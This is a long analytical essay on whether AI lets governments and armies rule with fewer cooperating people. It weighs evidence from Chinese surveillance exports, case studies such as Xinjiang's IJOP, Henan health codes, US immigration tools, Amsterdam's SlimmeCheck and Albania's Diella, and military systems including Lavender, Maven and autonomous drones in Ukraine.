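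According to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Huawei's technology facilitated digital repression in dictatorships but had no detectable effect in democracies. An earlier paper on Africa with the same title suggests this is because democracies generally have transparency laws and independent media that can expose abuse, and officials who break privacy laws there are more likely to face prosecution.

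If those checks explain the difference, technology that does little harm in a democracy could become dangerous after a government has weakened its courts and newspapers. A finding of no effect also doesn't rule out a small one. Much of what Huawei sells is ordinary network equipment, so the study is better evidence about digital technology in general than about AI.

*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that existing scholarship substantially overstates how far China exports digital repression. It combines GDELT's data on unrest with trade statistics and data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The study of AI exports also uses GDELT, so part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose countries and count sales, which company announcements record unevenly.

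The International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, also reports no apparent unified Chinese strategy for exporting repression in *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology*. This finding is still compatible with the Huawei result, because a police chief can use cameras against the opposition even if the company sold them purely for profit.

Weak democracies matter most for the claim that AI turns democracies into dictatorships, because they can most easily become either more or less democratic. Beraja and colleagues group them with dictatorships, so the study's averages can't show whether imported AI tips weak democracies into dictatorship or mainly helps rulers who already face no effective opposition.

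### Technology from before ChatGPT

All of these estimates are based on older technology. Xu's budget data end in 2007, the Chinese police contracts in 2019 and the export deals in 2021, before language models came into wide use. Newer AI might suppress unrest more effectively, or less effectively if people have learned to avoid it, and these data are too old to show which.

Police hiring figures suggest that newer AI could make a difference in desk work. Facial recognition identifies people in pictures, but somebody still has to read the reports, compare messages and decide which of a suspect's friends to investigate. Chinese police departments shifted their recruitment towards this kind of work after buying facial recognition. Language models can now do some of it, so the next round of hiring data could show whether police are replacing their analysts as well as their patrols, or whether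 the new systems produce so many leads that police need more of both.

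## Case studies of surveillance and administrative systems

Beraja and colleagues could count the facial recognition contracts that Chinese police signed, but they could not observe what officers did after the software reported a match. A case study can follow one system from the official who ordered it to the person it flags.

### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, compares six systems. Two are from dictatorships: the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. The other four are from democracies: Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, SlimmeCheck, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick out suspected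 militants in Gaza.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez looked for systems from different kinds of regime that used machine learning or similar statistics and had enough public documentation in English. Each system also had to fit an earlier framework of authoritarian AI, as a tool for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. They then traced each one through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, purchase, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, outside oversight, built-in safeguards and present state.

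The researchers found several of the same features in democracies and dictatorships, which they had expected to differ significantly. In both, police link many databases and use records that other agencies collected for other purposes. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying fares easier, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Before major holidays, they also arrested people who had protested in the past. British police vans also draw on databases from outside law enforcement, according to the paper's mapping of features.

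The overlap between democracies and dictatorships is smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests. Only three of the 15 features in its mapping appear in both: wide data integration, the use of administrative records, and arbitrary signs of suspicion. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, also noted that pre-emptive repression and control of information appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while mostly nominal safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

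That difference affects whether people can still resist. American police have to record why they searched Flock's data, and many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to use. But because the rule exists, a journalist or judge can show that officers ignored it. In Russia, a 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services from its limits. Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's cameras identified after his solo protest, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

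Because of how Sania, Ziosi and Barez chose their six cases, their comparison can show that democracies can build AI with authoritarian features, but not how common such features are in democracies' AI systems. The paper also doesn't examine features that might restrain abuse, which it leaves for later work, so a system under a strong court could look much the same in its results as one under no court.

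To take those restraints into account, it helps to ask who ordered each system, what AI does in it, who can refuse or appeal, and whether anyone has cut it back.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Chinese government began a campaign of mass detention in Xinjiang in late 2016, officially against terrorism. In March 2016, China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, had announced that it would build a system to collect data on people's everyday behaviour and flag anything unusual. One of its subsidiaries supplies the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Most of what outsiders know about how police use the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app officers use to communicate with the platform and hired a German security company to reverse-engineer it.

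Officers enter details such as a person's height and car colour in the app. The platform also tracks phones, identity cards, vehicles and electricity use. It alerts the police when someone uses more electricity than normal, carries a phone registered to another person or leaves their home area without permission. Other grounds for suspicion include avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours and using any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp. An officer then investigates and reports back through the app.

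In Xinjiang, machine learning helps cameras recognise faces, and some of the algorithms connected to them try to detect whether a person is Uyghur. But according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, simple rules determine who is detained, not machine-learning predictions. A rule such as "investigate anyone whose electricity use doubles" requires no machine learning. Officials chose both the rules and the scale of the detentions, and one of their instructions was that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Xinjiang is therefore weak evidence for AI-driven control.

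The case also shows a limit of the argument that false positives will restrain rulers. By credible estimates, the authorities held up to one million of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps. Most of the behaviour that the IJOP flags has no clear link to terrorism, so nearly all its flags must be false positives if the aim is to detect terrorists. The government seems to have accepted these errors, perhaps because it distrusted the whole group and the victims could not organise.

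Detainees have no right to a lawyer, and their families have no independent courts or free press in China to turn to. Officials also have little room to refuse orders, because the app scores them on how well they complete their tasks and lets superiors monitor their work. Human Rights Watch concludes that one purpose of the app is to make sure officials carry out repressive orders efficiently.

The IJOP complicates the rule-through-AI reading, in which rulers need fewer people. It requires a great many officials to visit homes and gather data on everyone in every household, but it reduces their freedom to do the job badly on purpose. A policeman might once have skipped a neighbour's house and reported that all was well, but now his superior can see the gap. A ruler could gain much of what an obedient robot army would offer by making human subordinates easier to check, which takes far less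 advanced technology.

It is harder to say how well the system worked. Human Rights Watch examined a November 2017 version of the app but could not log in or connect to the platform's servers. It could therefore learn from the software what superiors wanted officers to do, but not how many alerts officers dismissed or how much data they made up. Nobody appears to have cut the system back, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* counts it among the systems still expanding.

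### Health codes in Henan

China's Covid health codes gave every user a colour, normally green, yellow or red, that determined whether they could travel, enter public places or even leave home. The central government wanted to control infection, and technology companies such as Alibaba helped run the system. People with a red code often received no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

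In 2022, depositors of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings after a corruption scandal, and some planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from traveling. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as using the system for political convenience.

The abuse was possible because a whole population already had to show a code at the door, and a few people could change the code's colour from an office. Artificial intelligence was almost incidental. The officials did not need to predict who might protest, since everyone with money in the banks had the same grievance, and they overrode the algorithm's judgement.

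The episode also suggests how a government can get enforcers to act against their conscience without knowing it. A station guard who would let a cheated pensioner through to a demonstration might well stop her if her phone marked her as infectious, thinking he was protecting other passengers. She couldn't appeal to his sympathy, because he wouldn't know he was blocking a protester. Dictators have always lied to their soldiers, but here officials could deceive each guard separately, about one person at a time.

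China's Covid health codes lost their power over daily movement when Beijing loosened its pandemic rules after the protests of late 2022. Public anger and economic strain helped end a system that had governed hundreds of millions of lives, as an account based on ordinary politics would predict. The government kept the cameras and identity checks it had before the pandemic, and it detained some of the protesters.

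### Iran's cameras and the January 2026 uprising

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras that used AI to detect women breaking the law requiring them to cover their hair and bodies. Many women kept breaking it. The state could identify them, but it still had to punish large numbers of people for something that much of the public no longer considered wrong.

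In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000 after the government used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias against the crowds. Vesteinsson's report for Freedom House refers only to thousands, so the true figure is very uncertain. Both accounts describe killing on a huge scale by people with guns.

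Iran's use of foreign militias is better evidence of the government's position than its cameras are. Rulers have long used foreign fighters against their own citizens because these fighters have no relatives in the crowd and nowhere to go if the government falls. If the Iranian leadership had no longer depended on its soldiers because of AI, it would have had little reason to use foreign militias. The evidence from Iran in early 2026 therefore weighs strongly against the idea that AI had replaced armed men.

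This case is weaker evidence about what AI could do elsewhere. The authorities bought these cameras to enforce a dress code, and cameras can't physically stop a crowd. They may be more useful in the weeks after an uprising, when police are looking for protesters who have gone home. A government that survived by shooting protesters might also decide to invest in finding organisers earlier, or in weapons that don't depend on anyone's willingness to fire.

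### Immigration enforcement in the United States

In the American case, an elected government wants to deport far more people. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026) collects press reports and studies about the government's use of AI. The Project is an advocacy group that strongly opposes the administration, so its own comments need more caution than the reporting it summarises.

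A CNN report describes ImmigrationOS, a platform that the data company Palantir developed under a $30 million contract. Officials can use it to approve raids, book arrests, produce legal documents and send people to detention or a deportation flight. The platform brings in tax and census data as well as banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Much of this is record-keeping rather than machine learning, but it gives AI tools more data to use.

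Other tools identify people directly. According to 404 Media, immigration agents in Chicago photographed people on the street with an app called Mobile Fortify to check whether they were citizens. People cannot decline the scan, and the government can keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of Americans. State and local police also ran more than 4,000 immigration-related searches of a national network of licence-plate cameras, many of them for federal agents.

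When agencies merge their data, fewer people have a chance to refuse a request for it. If an official wanted a list of people in one city who owe student debt, have a disability and recently moved money abroad, three or four agencies with separate databases would have to agree, and each has lawyers who might object. With one linked database, an analyst could produce the list in an afternoon. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Palantir was helping to compile data on Americans, and that the administration was seeking access to bank account numbers, student debts and medical claims. With that data, a tool for finding immigrants could be used to find anyone.

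Thousands of towns, businesses and homeowners' associations separately run Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras. Sania, Ziosi and Barez found that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state limits on the data, even though having so many operators should give many people a chance to refuse. If one police chief turns down a request, an agent may find another in the next county who will grant it. Scattered ownership also makes the network hard to dismantle, because no single council or company controls all of it. Flock Safety cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

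Even so, more people can say no in the United States than in Xinjiang, as states and judges have done over voter rolls. Former Palantir employees condemned the company's work on deportations in a public letter. Suppliers can object too, as the AI company Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance. These refusals have slowed parts of the programme, but the immigration tools have kept spreading. The Guardian reported that the two main immigration agencies doubled their surveillance contracts to $310 million in 2025, and that the total reached $513 million in 2026.

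The agencies have also been hiring. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to pick out recruits with police experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks in person. NBC News found that the tool had also selected people with no such experience because the word "officer" appeared on their CVs. One of the clearest uses of AI in the deportation campaign was to get more armed people on the street faster. This fits the ordinary-politics reading better than a plan to govern without such people, although better software may later make some of the recruits unnecessary.

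An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned in August 2026 that these systems could work too fast for anyone to oversee them meaningfully, and that it was hard to hold someone responsible for mistakes. Both problems bear on whether AI is in control. If an agent detains whoever the app fails to recognise as a citizen, and his supervisor approves whatever the platform has queued, a database error can decide an arrest. Public reporting describes what the tools do, but not how often agents let someone go because they disbelieved the software, which would settle the question.

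### What the federal inventories count

Immigration enforcement is only a small part of what the American government does with AI. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. According to a Brookings Institution review cited by Revolving Door Project, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. The Washington Post had earlier counted nearly 3,000 uses in 2025, but covered only 29 agencies.

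In both counts, the heaviest users were NASA and the departments of health, energy, justice and veterans affairs. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, was not among them. An inventory counts a chatbot that schedules meetings and a system that scans faces as one use each, so the totals are a poor measure of power over citizens. Some of the growth may also come from agencies reporting uses they had previously omitted. The immigration agencies, however, do not disclose all their tools, so the totals may understate their use of AI.

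By August 2025, more than 148,000 civil servants had left the US federal government since Trump took office. Its chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, said that AI was "100%" how the administration planned to make up for the losses. Dismissing officials and expecting software to do their work fits the prediction that governments will come to rule through AI. But American conservatives have long wanted a smaller bureaucracy, and a plan to replace people with AI doesn't show that AI can do their work. The administration has since started a scheme to hire 1,000 technology specialists.

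The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, used AI to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool marked more than 2,000 of them. It had valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000. An experienced contracts officer would have noticed this quickly, so governments have reason to keep such people and may not learn of their mistakes after they leave.

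According to WIRED, DOGE staff also used a language model from Meta to sort federal workers' replies to an email that offered them the chance to resign. The documents WIRED described show only that replies were classified, though Revolving Door Project presents this as a search for disloyalty. The same method could pick out critics with little extra effort. Journalists later asked the housing department how DOGE had used AI to choose rules and contracts to cancel. The department withheld more than 100 documents, on grounds that included "deliberative AI input". People can hardly appeal against a decision if the government treats the software's part in it as confidential.

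### The fraud detector that Amsterdam gave up

Amsterdam's welfare department built SlimmeCheck to identify benefit applications that might be fraudulent. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and it let outsiders test the system. During testing, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had a non-Western nationality. The city ran a pilot, published the results and then dropped the system, citing data that showed it did worse than the existing method.

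Of the six systems that Sania, Ziosi and Barez studied, this is the only one that a government is known to have formally dismantled. They think clear test results made the decision easier, because officials could cite a number instead of admitting bad judgement. But tests alone are not enough. Outside experts also evaluated British police's use of facial recognition and criticised how much discretion it left to operators, yet 13 forces now use facial recognition vans.

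It probably also helped that Amsterdam had not dismissed the people who checked applications before, so it could return to the old method at once, and that no politician's survival depended on catching a few more fraudulent claims. A dictator who uses AI to watch his generals would not give it up because an audit found bias. SlimmeCheck is good evidence that a democratic city can reverse an AI project at the pilot stage, when reversal is easiest, but it doesn't show whether the same city could do so ten years after its last experienced caseworker had retired.

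### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any of these governments in giving AI a formal position. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, a chatbot that had helped people use the government's website, as minister responsible for public procurement. According to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), it was the first AI system in the world with a cabinet-level role. Albania is therefore a useful test of whether a formal title is enough to give AI power.

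Rama said that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption*, 2025). The government then played parliament a speech by the avatar, and opposition members banged on their desks. The avatar claimed in the speech that the constitution "doesn’t speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

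Little of this changed who made decisions. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the avatar was still giving website visitors simple answers. After a year, Diella had no staff, budget or building, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were only just complete. The government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the main opposition party took the issue to the Constitutional Court.

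Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The officials' guilt remains unproven, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But the case shows that power over an AI minister would lie with anyone who could change its software or the data it received. They could steer a contract to a friend, and the decision would carry the authority of a supposedly impartial machine.

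Rama's latest plan is more modest. On 17 November 2026 he presented a new system of centralised procurement (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026), which Diella introduced in a video message (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). AI is to analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will also keep a file on each business, so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). A second AI system, Gjoni, will be added. Rama now says that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

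So far, the title has brought Rama publicity and given the AI almost no power. Both are typical of ordinary politics, as is the delay between an announcement and a working system. The routine tasks in the new plan deserve more attention than the title. If officials reject every bidder that the software rates as risky, the software will in effect decide who can win a public contract, even though a human signs the award. The manual check could prevent this, provided a losing firm can see how the software rated it and someone has the authority to reverse the result.

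### What would have happened without AI

These cases were not chosen at random. People study Xinjiang because of the camps and Diella because it is strange, while a ministry that uses AI to sort its post gets little attention. To find out how typical the troubling cases are, a researcher could draw 100 entries at random from the American inventories and ask the same questions about each. The sample would miss secret tools, but it would give a rough idea of how many ordinary systems affect people's ability to refuse or appeal.

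It is harder to know what a government would have done with older methods. Under Mao, China tied people to the place where they were registered, and police could detain anyone who left it. The system relied on paper files and informers, so mass control of movement doesn't require AI. Human Rights Watch suggests that Xinjiang's system restores a similar degree of control while allowing most workers to move where the economy needs them. If so, AI's main contribution may have been to reduce the economic damage from repression, which affects how long a government can keep it up. The detentions might well have happened without AI.

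Among these cases, only Amsterdam compared its algorithm with the method already in use, so the city could see what AI added. Xinjiang's authorities, like Amsterdam, began with a pilot, but they have not disclosed its results.

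## Automation in recent wars

Armies are a better test than welfare offices of the claim that rulers will stop needing people, because soldiers who refuse to fight can bring down a government, while a caseworker who ignores a fraud alert holds up one payment. Since 2023, armies have used AI to propose targets in Gaza and Iran and to steer weapons in Ukraine. The main questions about each system are how many people have to cooperate before it can kill anyone and whether any of them can stop it.

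### Three levels of autonomy

With a decision-support system, a person approves or rejects each proposed target, and other people then fly the aircraft or launch the missile.

A self-guiding weapon steers itself to a target that a person chose. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that an operator usually finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it, and that software then steers for the last seconds of the attack, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy.

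Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) explains that an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, using data from cameras, radar or heat sensors. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A landmine fits much of this description and contains no AI, so the existence of autonomous weapons doesn't show that machines are taking over from people. How large an area the weapon can search, and for how long, also matters.

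A self-guiding drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software, so someone who films a drone hitting a truck can't tell whether a person marked the truck first. Most of the evidence also comes from armies and manufacturers, who may exaggerate what their weapons can do or hide how they use them.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli army's Lavender system in +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names.

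Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, according to the investigation quoted in Longreads (2024). One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, five officers working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in just over five days, compared with about two and a half years if they spent an hour on each.

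The officers put the error rate at about 10%. This presumably means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, or some 3,700 people. (If Lavender had wrongly listed 10% of all harmless people, the list would have been several times longer, since Gaza has about two million inhabitants.)

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to GZERO Media, it did not deny that Lavender exists in a statement to CNN. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and outsiders cannot check the error rate without the data. The system's existence is therefore well supported, but the figures rest on anonymous testimony.

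If the officers are right, hardly anyone used the power to stop a strike. An officer could reject a name and a pilot could refuse to drop the bomb, but the officer had only seconds to decide, and the pilot probably did not know how the name got on the list. This still falls short of AI control, because commanders chose to allow such brief checks and could have ordered longer ones. *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that central systems in military institutions often escape formal oversight, so people outside the army were less likely to demand longer checks.

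Lavender also shows how surveillance can feed into targeting. Scoring almost everyone in a territory requires data on almost everyone, and an army with that data can turn it into a list of people to kill without sending anyone to follow them.

### Maven in the American operations of 2026

The United States used a larger decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran. Palantir built it to put satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical sequence. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects it, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the weapons that could reach it. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or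 nine separate systems.

Maven also includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to Washington Post sources cited in Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them while the United States was planning its attack on Iran. Press reports also say American forces used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but much less is public about its role there.

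The war began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks they were striking 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. The military counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April (Vision of Humanity, 2026).

A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared some of the targets before the war. If each target took an analyst an hour to review, about 42 analysts on duty around the clock could have handled the first day's targets. The United States has far more analysts than that, so the pace alone can't show whether the checks were careful. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed.

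Admiral Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. His statement describes who has authority, and Israeli officers also had that authority. It does not specify how long the humans had to decide, how often they rejected a proposal or what happened to those who did.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) discusses a New York Times report in which officials said an American investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor reports that the building had previously been part of a military complex. An outdated record could explain the mistake whether a person or a program selected the building, so the finding of American responsibility does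 not establish that AI caused the strike.

Maven is the clearest evidence that AI can reduce the staff an army needs for one task. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 still needed aircrews, mechanics and sailors to carry out any strike. But disagreement is easier to keep quiet among 20 people than among 2,000, and a commander can more easily pick 20 who won't object.

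Far more people now use Maven. It had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers about 80,000 a year or so later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) quotes Anthony King, who wrote a book on AI and war and thinks writers have treated AI too much as a technology and neglected how armies organise themselves around it. Maven fits his point, because an army could use the same software to dismiss analysts or to equip every headquarters to find more targets. The growth in users suggests that the Americans have mostly used it to find more targets.

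Refusals by two suppliers have delayed the Pentagon's Maven project but not stopped it. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but American forces kept using its model, Claude, in Iran during the dispute. The Pentagon's research chief admitted that relying on one AI company had made it hard to switch, and he promised never to depend on a single one again.

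### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Most drones near the front in Ukraine were at first controlled remotely, which made them easy to jam. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, left disillusioned for this reason. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem. This guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025, then in 2026 to drones that attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front.

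CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. If each crew launches as many drones as before, a rise from 15% to 75% would let Ukraine hit five times as many targets with the crews it has, or the same number with about a fifth of the crews.

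These rates come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so they may be optimistic. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module costing from $150, claims the module raises hit rates two to five times. But a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against moving vehicles. The ministry has since tested for this weakness, requiring drones in September 2026 to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot's help.

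The high rates also don't apply to every kind of drone. Only 10–12% of Ukraine's long-range drones hit their targets, compared with 3–5% of Russia's Shahed drones, according to unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026). Long-range drones have to get past air defences, and better steering in the last few hundred metres doesn't help those stopped before then.

Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By September 2026 it had used more than 10,000 of a single model, the American-designed Hornet, in three months. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance. Far fewer strikes have been confirmed. RSIS (2026) cites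 130 on Russian supply vehicles that analysts could identify in May, although they would have missed any that nobody filmed.

It is unclear whether the Hornet is a self-guiding weapon or an autonomous one. RSIS calls it semi-autonomous, while Rozouvan describes a system that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human decides to use AI guidance, but someone could do that without choosing the target. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert tells the news agency UNN that he expects operators to remain necessary for years. But he also describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for the target on its own. Under the Red Cross definition, a drone that then attacked without further approval would be an autonomous weapon.

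### Drones that choose their targets

Russia has probably used autonomous weapons since early 2025. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes the V2U, a drone that carries a small Nvidia computer and can recognise and attack targets after launch. Ukrainian analysts found that versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need.

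The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front line. According to a New York Times investigation, one drone's software then selected a target, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead struck an apartment building, killing three civilians, including a 19-year-old student.

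The evidence is strong for a wartime incident but has gaps. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone would not prove they chose their targets, since they could have been following a programmed route. Ukrainian specialists found better evidence on an unencrypted Nvidia module, which contained terrain images and code listing the objects the system had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the hardware. But according to Rzeczpospolita, the two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also says that the computers came from other drones. Part of the case therefore depends on whether the drone in Zaporizhzhia was of the same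 kind.

A Ukrainian air-defence commander said of the attack that "machines are making decisions to strike". People had already trained the software to recognise propane tanks, chosen the petrol station and launched the drones. Salon calls this a less complete form of autonomy than the V2U's because the software picked only the final aiming point.

Even so, nobody could stop the strike after launch, because the drone had no radio link that would have let an operator see civilians near the tanks and steer away. The crew could refuse only before launch, from 14 kilometres away, when they could not know who would be there. Commanders could tell such a crew almost anything about the target, as with the station guards in Henan.

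More such weapons may already be in use. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator. But autonomous guidance can also mean navigating without satellite signals, so the Kyiv attack alone does not show that software chose the targets.

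### Robots on the ground

Ukraine also uses ground robots, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Its defence ministry counted 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August, a total that includes combat missions. A robot can haul 200 to 300 kilograms under fire. The ministry wants robots to take over as much front-line supply work as possible.

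The growth in robot missions comes mostly from more units using robots. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of units rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Each unit averaged about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. If the robots had begun to operate on their own, each unit should have completed more missions. The army also still needs trained operators, and it certified its first schools for them only in 2025 (*UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year*, 2026).

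Robots have also fought without infantry beside them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and flying drones. CSIS notes that people steered these machines by remote control. The robots kept their operators out of danger, but each operator could still have stopped steering them. According to Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026), President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that unmanned systems alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war and that its defenders had surrendered.

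Official counts of robot missions may be inflated, because units earn points for each mission and can exchange them for equipment, though the ministry says it logs every mission in its combat system. Figures for enemy losses are even less reliable. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Ukraine also says these losses are forcing Russia to send soldiers back on supply runs. If so, robots can replace soldiers only while new robots keep arriving.

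### Whether armies need fewer people

The table sets out where people can still stop a strike.

| System | What people decide | Who can stop a strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Whether to approve each name | The approving officer or the aircrew | Unnamed officers; the army disputes their account |
| Maven | Which target to strike and with what | Analysts, commanders and aircrews | Official statements, company demonstrations, press reports |
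| Ukrainian drones with last-mile guidance | Which target to mark | The operator, until jamming cuts the link | Interviews, official counts, makers' claims |
| Hornet | When to launch, and perhaps which target to hit | Unclear after launch | An unnamed defence source and technical descriptions |
| Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia | The area and the kind of object | Nobody after launch | Wreckage that Ukrainian specialists examined, and a press investigation |
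| Ukrainian ground robots | Where the robot goes and when it fires | The remote operator | Official counts and announcements |

Automation has reduced the number of people an army needs for each strike, but it has not yet clearly reduced the total number it needs. Ukraine seems to have used its gains to attack more often. Its ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and it has contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots this year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Those figures cover machines and missions but not crews, so they can't show how many people each drone requires.

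Chinese state television claimed to show one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified this. In the United States, an F-22 pilot recently gave general instructions to an uncrewed jet, whose software carried them out. The American air force plans to have more than 150 such jets by 2030, which would add to its crewed aircraft rather than replace all of them.

A swarm of 200 drones can't do most of what soldiers do. DroneXL (2026), citing analysts at CSIS and the British think tank RUSI, points out that drones complement infantry and artillery and can't hold a trench. Drones also can't search a house or guard a parliament, which a ruler would need them to do if his soldiers left.

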